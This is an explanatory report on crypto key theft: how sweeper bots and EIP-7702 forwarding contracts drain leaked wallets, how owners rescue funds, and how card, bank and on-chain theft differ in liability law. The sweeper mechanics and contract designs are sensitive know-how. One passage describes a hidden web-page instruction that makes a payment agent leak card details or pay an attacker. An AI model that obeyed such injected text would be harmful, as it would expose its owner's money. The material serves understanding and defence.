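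This address has money in it. The same key controls the same address on Base, BNB Smart Chain and other blockchains that follow Ethereum's account rules, so the bot can check those too.

The bot then signs the transfers. A plain payment of ether uses 21,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. If the address holds $B$ ether and each unit of gas costs $p$ ether, the bot can empty it by sending the thief $B - 21{,}000p$. A well-designed bot moves the USDT first, because a token transfer also needs ether for its fee.

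Finally, the bot keeps the key and watches for later deposits. Ethereum transactions usually wait in a public queue, the mempool, until a block includes them, so the bot can detect a deposit before it goes through and have its own transfer ready.

### How soon a sweeper arrives

The evidence that thieves take funds quickly is strongest for keys they already have. Schneier on Security (2019) describes how the security researcher Adrian Bednarek sent small amounts of ether to addresses with weak, guessable keys. One deposit disappeared within seconds. He then put a dollar into a previously unused address with a weak key, and a different thief took it just as quickly, beating the first thief by milliseconds. Both had apparently computed a long list of weak keys in advance.

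More recent data support this. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, a paper by Shao, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined 100 addresses whose private keys were public. About 86% of the withdrawals matched the paper's pattern for a sweep, in which nearly all of a deposit leaves within two blocks, or about 24 seconds on Ethereum.

The evidence on how quickly thieves find newly leaked keys is mostly anecdotal. CryptoGlobe (2020) reported the story of a Reddit user who left a seed phrase in code on GitHub and lost $1,200 in ether in under 100 seconds. There seems to be no published test in which researchers put funded wallet keys on GitHub and timed the thefts.

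Other tests found thieves to be less thorough. For *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), researchers put $1.26 into each of 100 Ethereum wallets and gave the keys to scammers who posed as technical support. The scammers emptied 35 of the wallets. Nine scammers asked the researchers to deposit more, between $500 and $3,500, so some of the other wallets may have been left alone because they held too little. The results don't show how quickly the scammers used the keys.

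For *I lost my wallet(s)!* (2021), the blogger daknob put $10 in each of ten Bitcoin wallets and posted the keys as QR codes on social media, forums and a website. After 24 hours, all the money was still there. A bot that searches text would miss a key in a picture, so this result is consistent with the Reddit user's story. It suggests that the place and format of a leak matter a lot.

### What happened to 75 cloud keys

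The best test of how quickly someone uses a key leaked on GitHub involved keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes how the company put a working AWS key in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes.

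Outsiders used the keys 139 times, and in 134 cases they only checked that the key worked. The other five uses came from one computer, whose operator listed the machines and databases in the account. Outsiders made 38 of the uses after the repository had been hidden again, so hiding it did not make the key safe. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only a minute, but there were only 15 of these.

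GitHub's scanner reported the keys to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. This was slower than the attackers' scanners, but the owner didn't have to do anything, and no one can restrict a leaked wallet key in this way.

Codatus could also see each check, because AWS records every use of a key. Checking a wallet key against the public ledger leaves no record for the owner to find, so the owner may not notice a leak until the funds are stolen.

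The six-minute delay probably doesn't apply to wallets. Codatus made existing repositories public, while the Reddit user uploaded a secret to GitHub as part of a project. Different bots may watch for these two events. Codatus also has an interest in the result because it plans to sell a service that warns about such changes, but the test is simple enough for someone else to repeat.

### Bidding for the same deposit

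Several thieves may each run a bot with the same key. When 0.1 ETH arrives at the key's address, each bot signs a transfer from it with the same nonce, so the blockchain can accept only one. The bots compete by offering higher fees to whoever assembles the next block.

Under the default settings of Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum node, a transaction can replace a waiting one with the same nonce only if it raises the fee by at least 10%. If the first bot offers a fee $f$ and each later bid is the smallest allowed, the fee after $n$ replacements is $f \times 1.1^n$. It reaches the whole deposit $V$ when

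$$n = \frac{\ln(V/f)}{\ln 1.1}.$$

If each replacement transaction raises the fee by 10%, it takes about 90 replacements for a fee that starts at 0.00002 ETH to consume a 0.1 ETH deposit. Bots can make these replacements quickly, or skip most of them by bidding high at the start.

Someone deposited 500.2 ETH at an address that old versions of the Parity wallet generated if the user left the recovery phrase blank, so anyone could work out its key. Two blocks later, a thief spent 250.1 ETH on the transaction fee and took the other 250.1. Shao and colleagues suspect that the thief was a bot that always offered half of whatever arrived as the fee.

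Bitcoin sweepers also outbid each other. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* quotes a hobbyist who sends small amounts to compromised wallets to watch this happen. The hobbyist says bots will pay up to 99.9% of a deposit in fees.

The bidding can leave the winning thief with very little, but the owner still loses everything. The owner can join the bidding with the same key, but gets no preference for being the owner. Any amount left after the fee is profit for the thief, so the thief has no reason to stop bidding before the owner does.

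### Why sending ether can make the loss worse

Suppose the sweeper in the earlier example took only the 0.5 ETH, perhaps because its author hadn't programmed it to take tokens. The 200 USDT is still in the wallet, but the owner has no ether there to pay the fee for moving it. If the owner sends a little ether from another wallet, the sweeper takes it before the owner can use it, and will do the same if the owner tries again.

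Other thieves have the same problem, so tokens can remain for a long time at an address whose key is public. Scammers use this as bait. *Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an address with a published key and about 3,482 USDT. People who find the key send ether to pay the fee for moving the tokens, and a sweeper takes the ether. The tokens can't be moved anyway, because their issuer has frozen them.

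This address accounted for 5,735 (28%) of the 20,443 sweeps that Li and colleagues found. Many of the people who lost ether there were presumably trying to steal the USDT, so not all the victims counted are owners whose keys leaked.

Money deposited in another service can be hard to rescue for a similar reason. The Reddit user still had nearly $700 in Compound, a lending service, but expected the bot to take the money as soon as it returned to the wallet.

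### Forwarding code under EIP-7702

An ordinary bot needs a second transaction to steal a deposit, which leaves a short gap between the deposit and the theft. A thief can close this gap with EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary address use a contract's code. Ethereum introduced it in May 2025 for legitimate uses, such as combining several actions in one transaction or letting someone else pay the transaction fee.

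*EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes delegation, the process of storing a pointer to a contract at an account's address. Whoever has the private key signs an authorisation containing the blockchain it applies to, the contract's address, and the account's current nonce. Anyone can submit this authorisation and pay the fee, so a thief can use it on an address with no ether. The network recovers the signer's address from the signature, as it does for a payment, and stores the pointer there.

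From then on, a plain payment of ether to the address runs the contract's code. If the contract is a sweeper, it forwards the ether to the thief in the same transaction, so the owner has no chance to move it first.

The pointer doesn't expire. A thief can also make one signature work on every blockchain that supports the feature, as long as the account's nonce matches there.

Most of these contracts are short. *CrimeEnjoyor* (2026), a post on the security blog nullteilerfrei, traces three generations of a common family. In the first, anyone, including a rival thief or a defender, could change the address that received the stolen ether. The second disguised the code but kept this flaw. The third permanently set the receiving address when the thief created the contract, and added functions for taking tokens and ether already in the account.

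A forwarding contract needs separate functions for tokens because a normal token payment only updates the balances in the token's own contract and doesn't run the recipient's code. If an agent receives its income in USDC, a basic forwarding contract won't move it, but a thief with the key can still take it by signing an ordinary transfer.

Forwarding also means that thieves compete to control the address's delegation when a deposit arrives, instead of bidding for each deposit. The bait address's delegation changed 98,559 times in ten months, or about once every four or five minutes on average. Across Ethereum, Li and colleagues found that 83.5% of malicious delegations were followed by another malicious one.

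This is good evidence that many of the keys had leaked and that several thieves had them. More direct evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who found keys on GitHub for 4,189 addresses that had been used on Ethereum. Thieves had attached sweeper contracts to 4,081 of them, or 97%. Thieves are therefore very likely to find a used key eventually if it stays public, though the figure doesn't show how long that takes.

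### Why thousands of delegations caught little ether

At the end of May 2025, the trading firm Wintermute said that over 97% of all EIP-7702 delegations pointed to contracts with the same sweeper code. Shao and colleagues later studied 7,824 exposed Ethereum addresses that thieves had delegated to 49 contracts. They found that the thieves had taken only 25.86 ETH this way, an average of about 0.003 ETH per address.

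The two results are compatible because Wintermute counted delegations, not money. A thief can delegate an empty address as easily as one that holds funds, and can do so for every key on a list. According to *Post Pectra 'Malicious' Ethereum Contracts Are Trying to Drain Wallets* (2025), attackers had spent about 2.88 ETH to authorise some 79,000 addresses, or less than 0.00004 ETH each. The receiving address for the most used contract had not yet received any ether.

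Many of these addresses had probably been empty for years. Their keys were already public, so ordinary sweepers had plenty of time to take the money. The simplest contracts could catch only new deposits, and few people send ether to an abandoned test account.

The feature was also about three weeks old when Wintermute published its figure. Wallet companies had not yet brought in many legitimate users, so thieves with long lists of keys could easily make up most of the total. The share fell as other people began to use the feature. Li and colleagues found that 4.67 million of the 6.68 million delegations on Ethereum through February 2026, or about 70%, were malicious.

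Even that figure depends heavily on October 2025, when thieves made 3.28 million malicious delegations, sometimes with as many as 1,000 in a single transaction. Without that month, the malicious share would be about 44%. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) linked over 63% of authorisation transactions on seven blockchains to attacks on ordinary accounts, but that percentage counts transactions, which can each contain many delegations, so it isn't directly comparable.

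Thieves can target many accounts cheaply, but few of them have yielded anything. Li and colleagues found that by the end of February 2026, sweeper contracts had taken 122.98 ETH across Ethereum from 5,745 accounts, under 1% of the 607,694 that had ever pointed to one. The largest theft took 11.9 ETH that somebody sent to a delegated address in July 2025, enough to pay for the 79,000 early authorisations four times over.

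The thieves spent at most about 49 ETH on fees in total, so as a group they made a profit. But 19 receiving addresses got more than 86% of the stolen ether, and many of the other thieves may have lost money.

These totals leave out tokens, so they understate what such contracts can steal. In June 2026, an attacker compromised the website of Polymarket, a betting market, and took an estimated $2.94 million from at least 11 wallets. nullteilerfrei identifies the contract used as third-generation. The attacker seems to have tricked users into signing authorisations rather than using leaked keys, but anyone with a user's key could sign the same authorisation themselves.

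### What 103,402 ETH in losses includes

Total losses from leaked keys are much harder to measure than losses through one type of contract. Shao and colleagues searched 63,004 GitHub repositories and reported finding 16.3 million exposed private keys. They recorded losses on Ethereum for 3,765 of those keys, totalling 103,402 ETH.

The 16.3 million figure is misleading on its own because the search accepted any string of 64 hexadecimal characters. It must have collected many transaction hashes and other numbers that nobody had used as a key. Only about one string in 3,900 matched an Ethereum address with any transactions.

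A more serious problem with the loss figure is that it counts as lost all the ether ever received by addresses with exposed keys. The researchers didn't check who later spent the ether or whether it arrived before the key became public.

Suppose a developer moves 1 ETH into a test wallet and back out ten times, then accidentally publishes the wallet's key a year later, when the wallet is empty. The method would record a loss of 10 ETH, although nothing was stolen. A bot that sends ether to a compromised address and takes it back would add to the total in the same way.

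Shao and colleagues describe their results for known keys as 100% accurate because the keys really were exposed, which is fair for the keys but not for the losses. They also call their overall loss estimate a conservative lower bound, but it can't be a lower bound on theft because it includes the owners' own transfers, even though it leaves out tokens, as well as keys leaked on other sites.

They used a stricter test for addresses whose keys they had not found. A deposit counted as lost only if almost all of it left within two blocks, at a much higher gas price, and the address had a malicious delegation. This test would miss slower thefts, but its timing and amount criteria would exclude most ordinary spending. Applying those two criteria to the known keys would give a more useful figure.

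The money is also concentrated in a small number of very public addresses. The researchers recorded 46,391 ETH for 375 keys posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The GitHub total already includes nearly all of that, since adding the Stack Exchange results and removing duplicates raises the total by only about 0.3%. So a few hundred keys published in both places account for over two-fifths of the GitHub losses. Some well-known keys of this kind belong to test accounts that come with programming tools, and people who mistakenly send real money to them have not leaked their own keys.

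Besides the 500.2 ETH deposit, the paper documents the theft of 289 ETH sent to a default account of Hardhat, a tool for developing smart contracts. The thief kept 284.2 ETH and spent the other 4.8 on the transaction fee. But a few confirmed cases can't show how much of the 103,402 ETH was stolen.

The dollar totals are even less reliable. The paper values the GitHub losses at $456 million, based on a price of $4,408 per ETH that it dates to May 2025, but its case studies convert fees at about $3,450 per ETH. It also describes events from August 2025, so the higher price may come from a later month than May.

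Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a far lower total, with people using about 1,400 leaked keys to withdraw $7.29 million on Ethereum. Shao and colleagues suggest that their own total is more than 60 times as large because their newer data had more keys and transactions. They did find almost three times as many active keys, but their comparison lists only about 2% more transactions (432,902 against 425,000), which can't explain the difference.

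Part of the gap could come from converting old transactions at different prices, but much of it probably comes from what each team counted. The newer figure includes every deposit, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for withdrawals that misused a leaked key. Their $7.29 million is therefore closer to an estimate of theft, though it covers only the leaks they found.

### Rescuing what is left

An owner can sometimes save tokens that a sweeper has left behind by giving the sweeper nothing to intercept, for example by using a private bundle. The owner sends this list of transactions directly to the companies that assemble blocks instead of to the public mempool, and the companies include either all the transactions in the given order or none of them.

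In the earlier example, the first transaction in the bundle would send ether from a clean wallet to the leaked address. The second would use that ether to move the 200 USDT to a new address. An ordinary sweeper wouldn't detect the deposit until both transactions were in a block, when the tokens would already be gone. An owner with savings in a service such as Compound could withdraw them in the same bundle.

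If a thief has attached a forwarding contract to the account, the owner can't add ether to pay for a rescue, because the contract would send it away in the same transaction. The owner has to replace the account's delegation to that contract without adding ether, which EIP-7702 allows because another wallet can pay the fee. The owner signs an authorisation for a rescue contract, and a clean wallet submits it in a transaction that also calls the contract to move the tokens. The network updates the delegation before it runs the rest of the transaction, so the thief's code never runs.

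Some tokens are simpler to sweep. USDC, for instance, lets a holder sign a transfer that somebody else can submit and pay for, so the address doesn't need to hold any ether.

The thief can use all these methods too. A new delegation by a thief also changes the account's nonce, which invalidates an authorisation the owner has already signed. On an address as contested as the bait account, the owner might have only a few minutes before having to sign again. The rescue contract also needs careful design, because a mistake could let a stranger choose where the tokens go.

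Most owners will need help with a rescue. Wintermute published the source code of one sweeper contract with a warning that directs victims to a hotline run by Flashbots, which develops systems for private bundles. There seems to be no public count of the hotline's attempted or successful rescues.

Li and colleagues recommend that wallets add a button to remove a malicious delegation. This would help an owner who had signed one bad authorisation by mistake, but it would do little if the key had leaked, because the thief could immediately restore the delegation. They also interpret the 603,487 accounts that still had a malicious delegation as evidence that victims failed to respond. But many of those accounts may be empty or abandoned, and an owner who had already moved to a new address would have little reason to clean up the old one.

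Their simplest and perhaps most useful advice is to tell anyone who regularly pays the old address to stop. If the agent earns money, its owner also has to replace the address in the agent's payment settings and anywhere else the agent has published it.

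## Why card fraud can be reversed and on-chain theft usually cannot

Suppose an agent publishes its settings file, which contains the number, expiry date and security code of its owner's US credit card, along with the private key to an Ethereum address holding $5,000 in ether. One thief spends $5,000 with the card and another takes the ether. The owner discovers both thefts three weeks later. The owner will probably pay nothing for the card purchase but lose all the ether.

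### The card purchase

The first thief orders $5,000 worth of camera lenses from an online shop. The shop sends the card details to its bank, which passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. In this step, called authorisation, the issuing bank checks the credit limit, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the purchase within a second or two. Approval sets aside part of the card owner's credit limit, but no money moves yet.

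The money moves over the next few days. In clearing, the shop's bank submits the final amount and the network works out what the banks owe each other. In settlement, the issuing bank pays the shop's bank, which pays the shop after deducting fees. By then the shop has probably sent the lenses.

When the owner reports the fraud, the issuing bank cancels the card number and removes the charge from the owner's bill. It then files a chargeback, the card-network procedure for taking a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank. The networks generally give the issuing bank 120 days to file in fraud cases. The merchant's bank recovers the $5,000 from the shop and usually adds a fee. The shop can contest the chargeback, for instance by showing that it delivered the lenses to the owner's home, but here they went to the thief.

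So the shop loses the lenses, the payment and the fee. If it had gone out of business, its bank would have to pay. The shop would probably have avoided the loss by using 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuing bank asks the buyer to confirm the purchase, often in the bank's app. If the thief had passed that check, the issuing bank would usually bear the loss. For online purchases without 3-D Secure, the merchant loses more often than the issuer, though America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* presents the issuers' side.

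The thief keeps the lenses in every case. Reversing the fraud only moves the loss from the cardholder to someone else.

### The wallet payment

The second thief signs a transfer of the ether and broadcasts it. The network can't distinguish the thief's signature from the owner's, because the same key produces both. A bank might notice that $5,000 of camera lenses is an odd purchase for this customer, but Ethereum only checks that the signature and nonce are valid and that the address holds enough to cover the transfer and its fee.

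In each 12-second slot, Ethereum picks a validator (a participant who has deposited ether as a guarantee of good behaviour) to propose a block. A transfer with a competitive fee usually enters one of the next few blocks. The ether is then at the thief's address, and the thief can send it elsewhere.

Finality comes later. Every 32 slots (6.4 minutes) there is a checkpoint, and validators vote on it. A checkpoint becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the deposited ether have voted for it and then for the next one. If the transfer enters a block $i$ slots after the last checkpoint, where $i$ is between 1 and 32, and the validators vote on time, it becomes final after about

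$$12(96 - i) \text{ seconds},$$

or between 12.8 and 19 minutes.

To undo a final transfer, validators would have to finalise a second, conflicting history. Each history needs votes from two-thirds of the deposits, so at least $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ of the deposits must back both. The protocol destroys the deposits of validators who sign contradictory votes, so recovering $5,000 this way would cost validators a third of all deposited ether, worth billions of dollars. The network's users could also agree to run changed software to reverse a transfer, but they won't do that for one wallet.

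The owner can compete with the transfer only in the seconds before it enters a block. They can't cancel it in the minutes between then and finality. The network occasionally drops a recent block, but the transfers in it normally go into a later one. The wait for finality mainly matters to recipients, such as an exchange that wants to be sure of a deposit before crediting it.

Three weeks later, nobody has a duty to refund the owner. The validators have no contract with the owner and don't know who the owner is. An exchange may be able to freeze the ether if the thief deposits it there, but otherwise the owner bears the whole loss.

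Speed doesn't explain the difference between the two thefts. A sweeper may have taken the ether within seconds of the leak, leaving the owner no time to move it first, but the transfer would have been just as final if the thief had waited until the twentieth day. The card purchase was authorised in a second or two, and the owner could still dispute it weeks later.

### Liability limits in the United States and Europe

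In the United States, the bank's duty to the cardholder comes from federal law, while the chargeback comes from the card networks' own rules. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation Z, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the amount taken before the cardholder told the bank, whichever is less. If the thief used only the card's details online, the cardholder owes nothing, because the bank had no means of identifying the person using the card.

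The $50 limit doesn't depend on a written complaint or a fixed deadline. It also covers business cards, though an organisation that gets at least ten cards for its employees can agree to different terms.

A cardholder can also dispute the charge as a billing error. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* requires the cardholder's written notice to reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the charge. The bank then has two full billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. In the meantime, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the bank can't try to collect it or report it as overdue.

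Once that period ends, the bank can't take back a credit it gave the cardholder, even if it later finds evidence that the charge was genuine. Card payments therefore also become final in a sense, but after an investigation.

Debit cards and other electronic transfers come under Regulation E, which protects consumers less because the limit depends on how quickly they report a problem. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the online federal code as of June 2026, gives a consumer two business days after learning that a card or other means of access is lost or stolen. A consumer who reports it in that time owes at most $50. For one who reports it later, the limit is

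$$\min\big(500,\ \min(50, A) + B\big) \text{ dollars},$$

where $A$ is the amount taken during the two days and $B$ is the amount taken afterwards that the bank can show a prompt report would have prevented.

In the CFPB's example, a card is stolen on Monday. Its owner finds out that day but doesn't report the theft until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The formula gives the smaller of $500 and $650, so the owner could owe $500. If the thief had instead taken $5,000 on Tuesday and nothing after that, the owner would owe only $50 despite the late report.

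Missing the other deadline can be much more expensive. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can be liable for the full amount of later transfers that reporting it would have prevented. The bank has to extend the deadlines if the consumer has a good reason for the delay, such as a long hospital stay.

Carelessness doesn't raise the limits on a consumer's liability. Under the CFPB's official comments, a consumer who writes the PIN on the debit card keeps the same protection. A wallet owner who publishes a private key makes a comparable mistake but can lose everything in the wallet.

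The EU's current rules come from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). The customer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it left the account. The bank or other payment provider must refund it by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud and reports its reasons to the authorities. The customer may have to pay up to €50 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, but can lose the full amount through gross negligence, which makes carelessness riskier than under the American rules. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, such as a code and a fingerprint, even a careless customer pays nothing.

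| Payment | Most the owner can normally lose | Deadline for reporting | Who must repay the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card, details used online | $0 | None for this limit; 60 days for a billing-error dispute | The issuing bank, which may recover it from the merchant |
| US debit card or electronic transfer | $50 or $500, but more for transfers after the 60-day deadline | Two business days after learning of the loss; 60 days after the statement | The owner's bank |
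| EU card or bank transfer | €50, or everything after gross negligence | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | The owner's payment provider |
| Ether in a wallet whose owner holds the key | Everything | None | Nobody |

### The CFPB's withdrawn proposal for crypto

In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some cryptocurrency payments. *Electronic Fund Transfers Through Accounts Established Primarily for Personal, Family, or Household* (2025) argued that "funds" in the law meant anything people use like money, including stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar). It also said that "accounts" could include wallets that people can use to buy goods or pay each other. If a hacker stole a customer's credentials, the customer could then have claimed the $50 and $500 liability limits.

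The CFPB withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, saying that it no longer matched the agency's priorities and that public comments had raised doubts about the proposal's interpretation of the law. The agency left open the possibility of new guidance but seems to have issued none since. In April 2026, Goodwin's *Cards, Payments, And Consumer Banking* described the CFPB as still retreating from regulation.

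Even if the CFPB had adopted the proposal, it would probably not have helped the owner in the example. Regulation E imposes duties on a "financial institution", defined as one that either holds the consumer's account or issues a means of access to it and agrees to provide transfers. An owner who generates a key and keeps it in a .env file has no such institution. The law also covers only accounts mainly for personal, family or household use, so it would exclude the account of an agent that runs a business.

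The proposal would have mattered more to people who keep cryptocurrency with an exchange, and they may have some protection without it. The CFPB cited a 2023 ruling against the crypto company Uphold, in which a federal district court held that cryptocurrency counts as "funds" under the law behind Regulation E. Withdrawing the proposal didn't overturn that ruling, but other courts don't have to follow it.

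The EU draws a similar line. It treats tokens pegged to a single official currency as electronic money, so a company that holds and transfers them for customers can fall under the payment rules. But when a wallet's owner has the only key, no company holds the tokens, so there is no provider to ask for a refund.

### When the agent makes the payment

An owner may have much less protection if the agent itself makes a bad payment than if a thief uses the card without the owner's consent.

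Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. The consumer is protected only after telling the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards. The examples are family members and co-workers, and it isn't clear how the rule applies to software. A court might instead treat the agent as the customer's own tool, but that would make the payment look even more like the customer's own.

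A hidden instruction on a web page could make an agent send its owner's card number to an attacker or pay the attacker directly. If the attacker uses the card number to spend $5,000, the purchase should count as unauthorised because the attacker obtained the card details by fraud. If the agent itself pays the attacker $5,000, a bank could reasonably argue that the customer authorised the payment, because the owner had allowed the agent to make payments and the attacker never had the card details. A merchant that took the money under false pretences might still face a chargeback, but the owner couldn't count on the unauthorised-use rules.

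A stolen wallet key is usually worse than a misused agent. Cardholders, however, may be worse off with a misused agent than with stolen card details, because the law clearly covers stolen details but may not cover a payment by the agent.

Some banks are trying to settle in their contracts whether a payment started by an AI agent counts as authorised. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo's terms, in effect since November 24, treat every such payment as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan Chase has similar terms that take effect on January 1, 2027, although it also says it doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts.

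These terms may not hold up in court. Under Regulation E, a contract can't raise a consumer's liability above the legal limits, and federal law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights. The banks could answer that the limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and that their terms state what the customer has authorised. That argument seems strong if the agent made an ordinary mistake and weaker if a criminal had taken control of it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

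*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is still working out who should be liable for payments that AI agents authorise, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. For now, the liability question mostly concerns future losses. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that October's reports didn't show widespread unauthorised transfers.

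### Bank transfers that are hard to recall

A bank transfer can be almost as hard to take back as a blockchain payment. Banks in many countries now offer instant transfers, which arrive within seconds and can't be canceled by the sender. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, has raised its limit from $1 million to $10 million per transfer. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but by then the thief may have moved it through several more accounts.

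American law also protects customers less when a criminal tricks them into making the transfer themselves. If a caller posing as a supplier persuades a customer to send $5,000, the customer has authorised the payment, so Regulation E's limits generally don't apply.

Since October 2024, by contrast, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank repays the customer, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The original transfer stays final, and the money may never be recovered from the thief.

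The British rule shows that a victim can get money back even when nobody can reverse the payment, if the law can require an institution to pay. A wallet owner lacks both remedies, because the ledger doesn't reverse transfers and there is usually no bank on either side to repay the loss. A future law could require insurance for wallets, but it would need to create a party to pay the claims.

### The case for irreversible payment

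Satoshi Nakamoto made a good argument for payments that nobody can reverse in the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. Because banks can reverse payments, they have to settle disputes, and the cost makes small purchases uneconomical. Sellers also have to worry about being cheated, so they ask customers for more personal information than they would otherwise need.

The main danger for an honest seller is a customer who receives the goods and then disputes the charge. A bank can't always tell this customer from a victim of theft. A shop that ships physical goods has a delivery record, but a company that sells data to software may have only a log showing that somebody downloaded the data.

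A simple calculation shows why small sales suffer most. Suppose a seller charges a price $P$ for something that costs $c$ to supply, and loses the price plus a fee $F$ whenever a customer wins a false dispute. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of sales, the average profit per sale is

$$P - c - q(P + F),$$

which falls to zero when $q = (P-c)/(P+F)$. With a dispute fee of $15, a shop selling $5,000 of lenses that cost it $4,500 breaks even when about 10% of its customers cheat. A company selling 50 cents' worth of data that costs it 40 cents breaks even when only about 0.65% do. These numbers are made up, but any fixed fee has a similar effect.

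This is a strong argument for using irreversible payments in protocols such as x402, where an agent may buy a few cents' worth of data from a company it has never dealt with. The seller can deliver immediately without knowing who owns the agent or worrying that the owner will later decide the agent bought the wrong thing and dispute the payment.

Irreversible payment also limits the power of intermediaries. An institution that can reverse payments can usually refuse them too, as the October restrictions show. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week, the firm blocks an unauthorised agent that tries to move a client's money. The banks cited security, but National Law Review also mentions their concern that agents would move customers' savings to accounts with better interest rates. An agent with its own wallet doesn't need a bank's permission to pay. Marino and Juels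 consider this independence dangerous because it also makes harmful payments hard to stop.

The arguments for irreversible payment are much weaker when applied to theft. Irreversibility protects an honest seller from a buyer who chose to make a purchase and then falsely disputes it. The owner in the example never chose to pay the thief, but the same rule stops the owner from reversing the payment.

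Escrow can give buyers some protection without a bank. A survey by Mao and colleagues describes a protocol from Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, in which the buyer's payment stays locked until a third agent has evaluated the work, then goes to the seller or back to the buyer. An attacker might corrupt the evaluator. Some competing protocols had only announced their escrow features when the survey was written. Escrow also protects only the payments that go through it, so it would not stop a thief with the private key from sending the ether to an ordinary address.

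Reversible payments also give the companies that run the system a reason to prevent fraud, which the CFPB's proposal described as one purpose of the 1978 law behind Regulation E. A bank that has to refund stolen money will spend some of its own on fraud detection, and it can spread the cost over millions of customers. With a wallet, the incentive falls almost entirely on the owner, who may have no practical way to detect a malicious package or router. That may be acceptable for an agent with $20 to spend on data, but it is a poor arrangement for savings.

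## Cases in which stolen crypto was frozen or returned

Blockchain payments are normally irreversible, but theft victims sometimes get money back. This happens only when somebody with power over the stolen asset, or over the blockchain that records it, decides to use that power.

News reports often call all of the following recoveries, although many victims have received nothing yet. A freeze stops the thief from moving the funds but leaves them where they are. Confiscation gives a government legal title to them. For example, the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* describes a claim to more than $15 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. In a reissue, the company behind a token destroys the frozen tokens and creates the same number at another address. Some thieves return the money themselves. In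 2021, a hacker took about $610 million from a service called Poly Network and sent nearly all of it back within about two weeks. The people who run a blockchain can also change its software to move money without a signature from the key that controls it.

### The DAO

The best-known change of this last kind followed a theft in June 2016. The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, held about 12 million ether. When an investor withdrew ether, the contract sent the payment before updating its record of what the investor was owed. An attacker used this flaw to request the same payment repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

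The contract's rules kept the stolen ether locked in an offshoot of the fund for several weeks, so Ethereum's users had time to argue about what to do. Developers wrote new software that would move the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract. Most of the network's operators adopted it, and the change took effect on July 20, 33 days after the theft. Investors could then withdraw one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. The theft is still in Ethereum's history because the new software didn't erase any earlier blocks.

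Ether holders voted informally, with votes weighted by holdings. About 87% of the vote favored the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Objectors said that the contract had done what its code allowed, and that rescuing one large fund would lead other victims to ask for the same. Some kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger, on which the attacker kept the stolen coins, became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

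In 2017, a user accidentally disabled a contract that many Parity wallets relied on, which locked up more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to restore it lost a vote the next year and never went ahead. After a much larger theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people wanted Ethereum to undo it. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, explained that this was no longer practical. The ether stolen from the DAO had been stuck in one place, but the Bybit thieves could move theirs immediately, and undoing those transfers would also have undone payments between people uninvolved in the theft.

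### Sui's validators and the Cetus theft

Validators on Sui, a smaller blockchain, acted much faster. On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, the attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before the validators stopped processing transactions from the attacker's addresses. That left $162 million, or 73% of the total, frozen on Sui.

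Freezing the money only required validators to ignore two addresses. To return it, they had to get around the signature check, since only the thief had the keys. The Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, described an upgrade that would let a chosen address act as the thief's addresses for only two transactions, both specified in advance. The money would go to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could approve a payment. Cetus, the foundation and the security auditor OtterSec would hold two keys each.

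Validators' votes counted in proportion to the coins they and their supporters had deposited, excluding the foundation's deposits. Validators with 90.9% of the deposits voted yes. The Defiant reports that less than 1% voted no, probably because of concerns about decentralisation. The vote ended on May 29, a week after the theft. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

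The vote didn't settle the objectors' valid concern about the validators' power. The validators had frozen the thief's two addresses before anybody voted, and they could freeze anyone else's in the same way. An owner's control of an address on Sui therefore depends partly on the validators' willingness to process its payments.

### Emergency councils on second-layer networks

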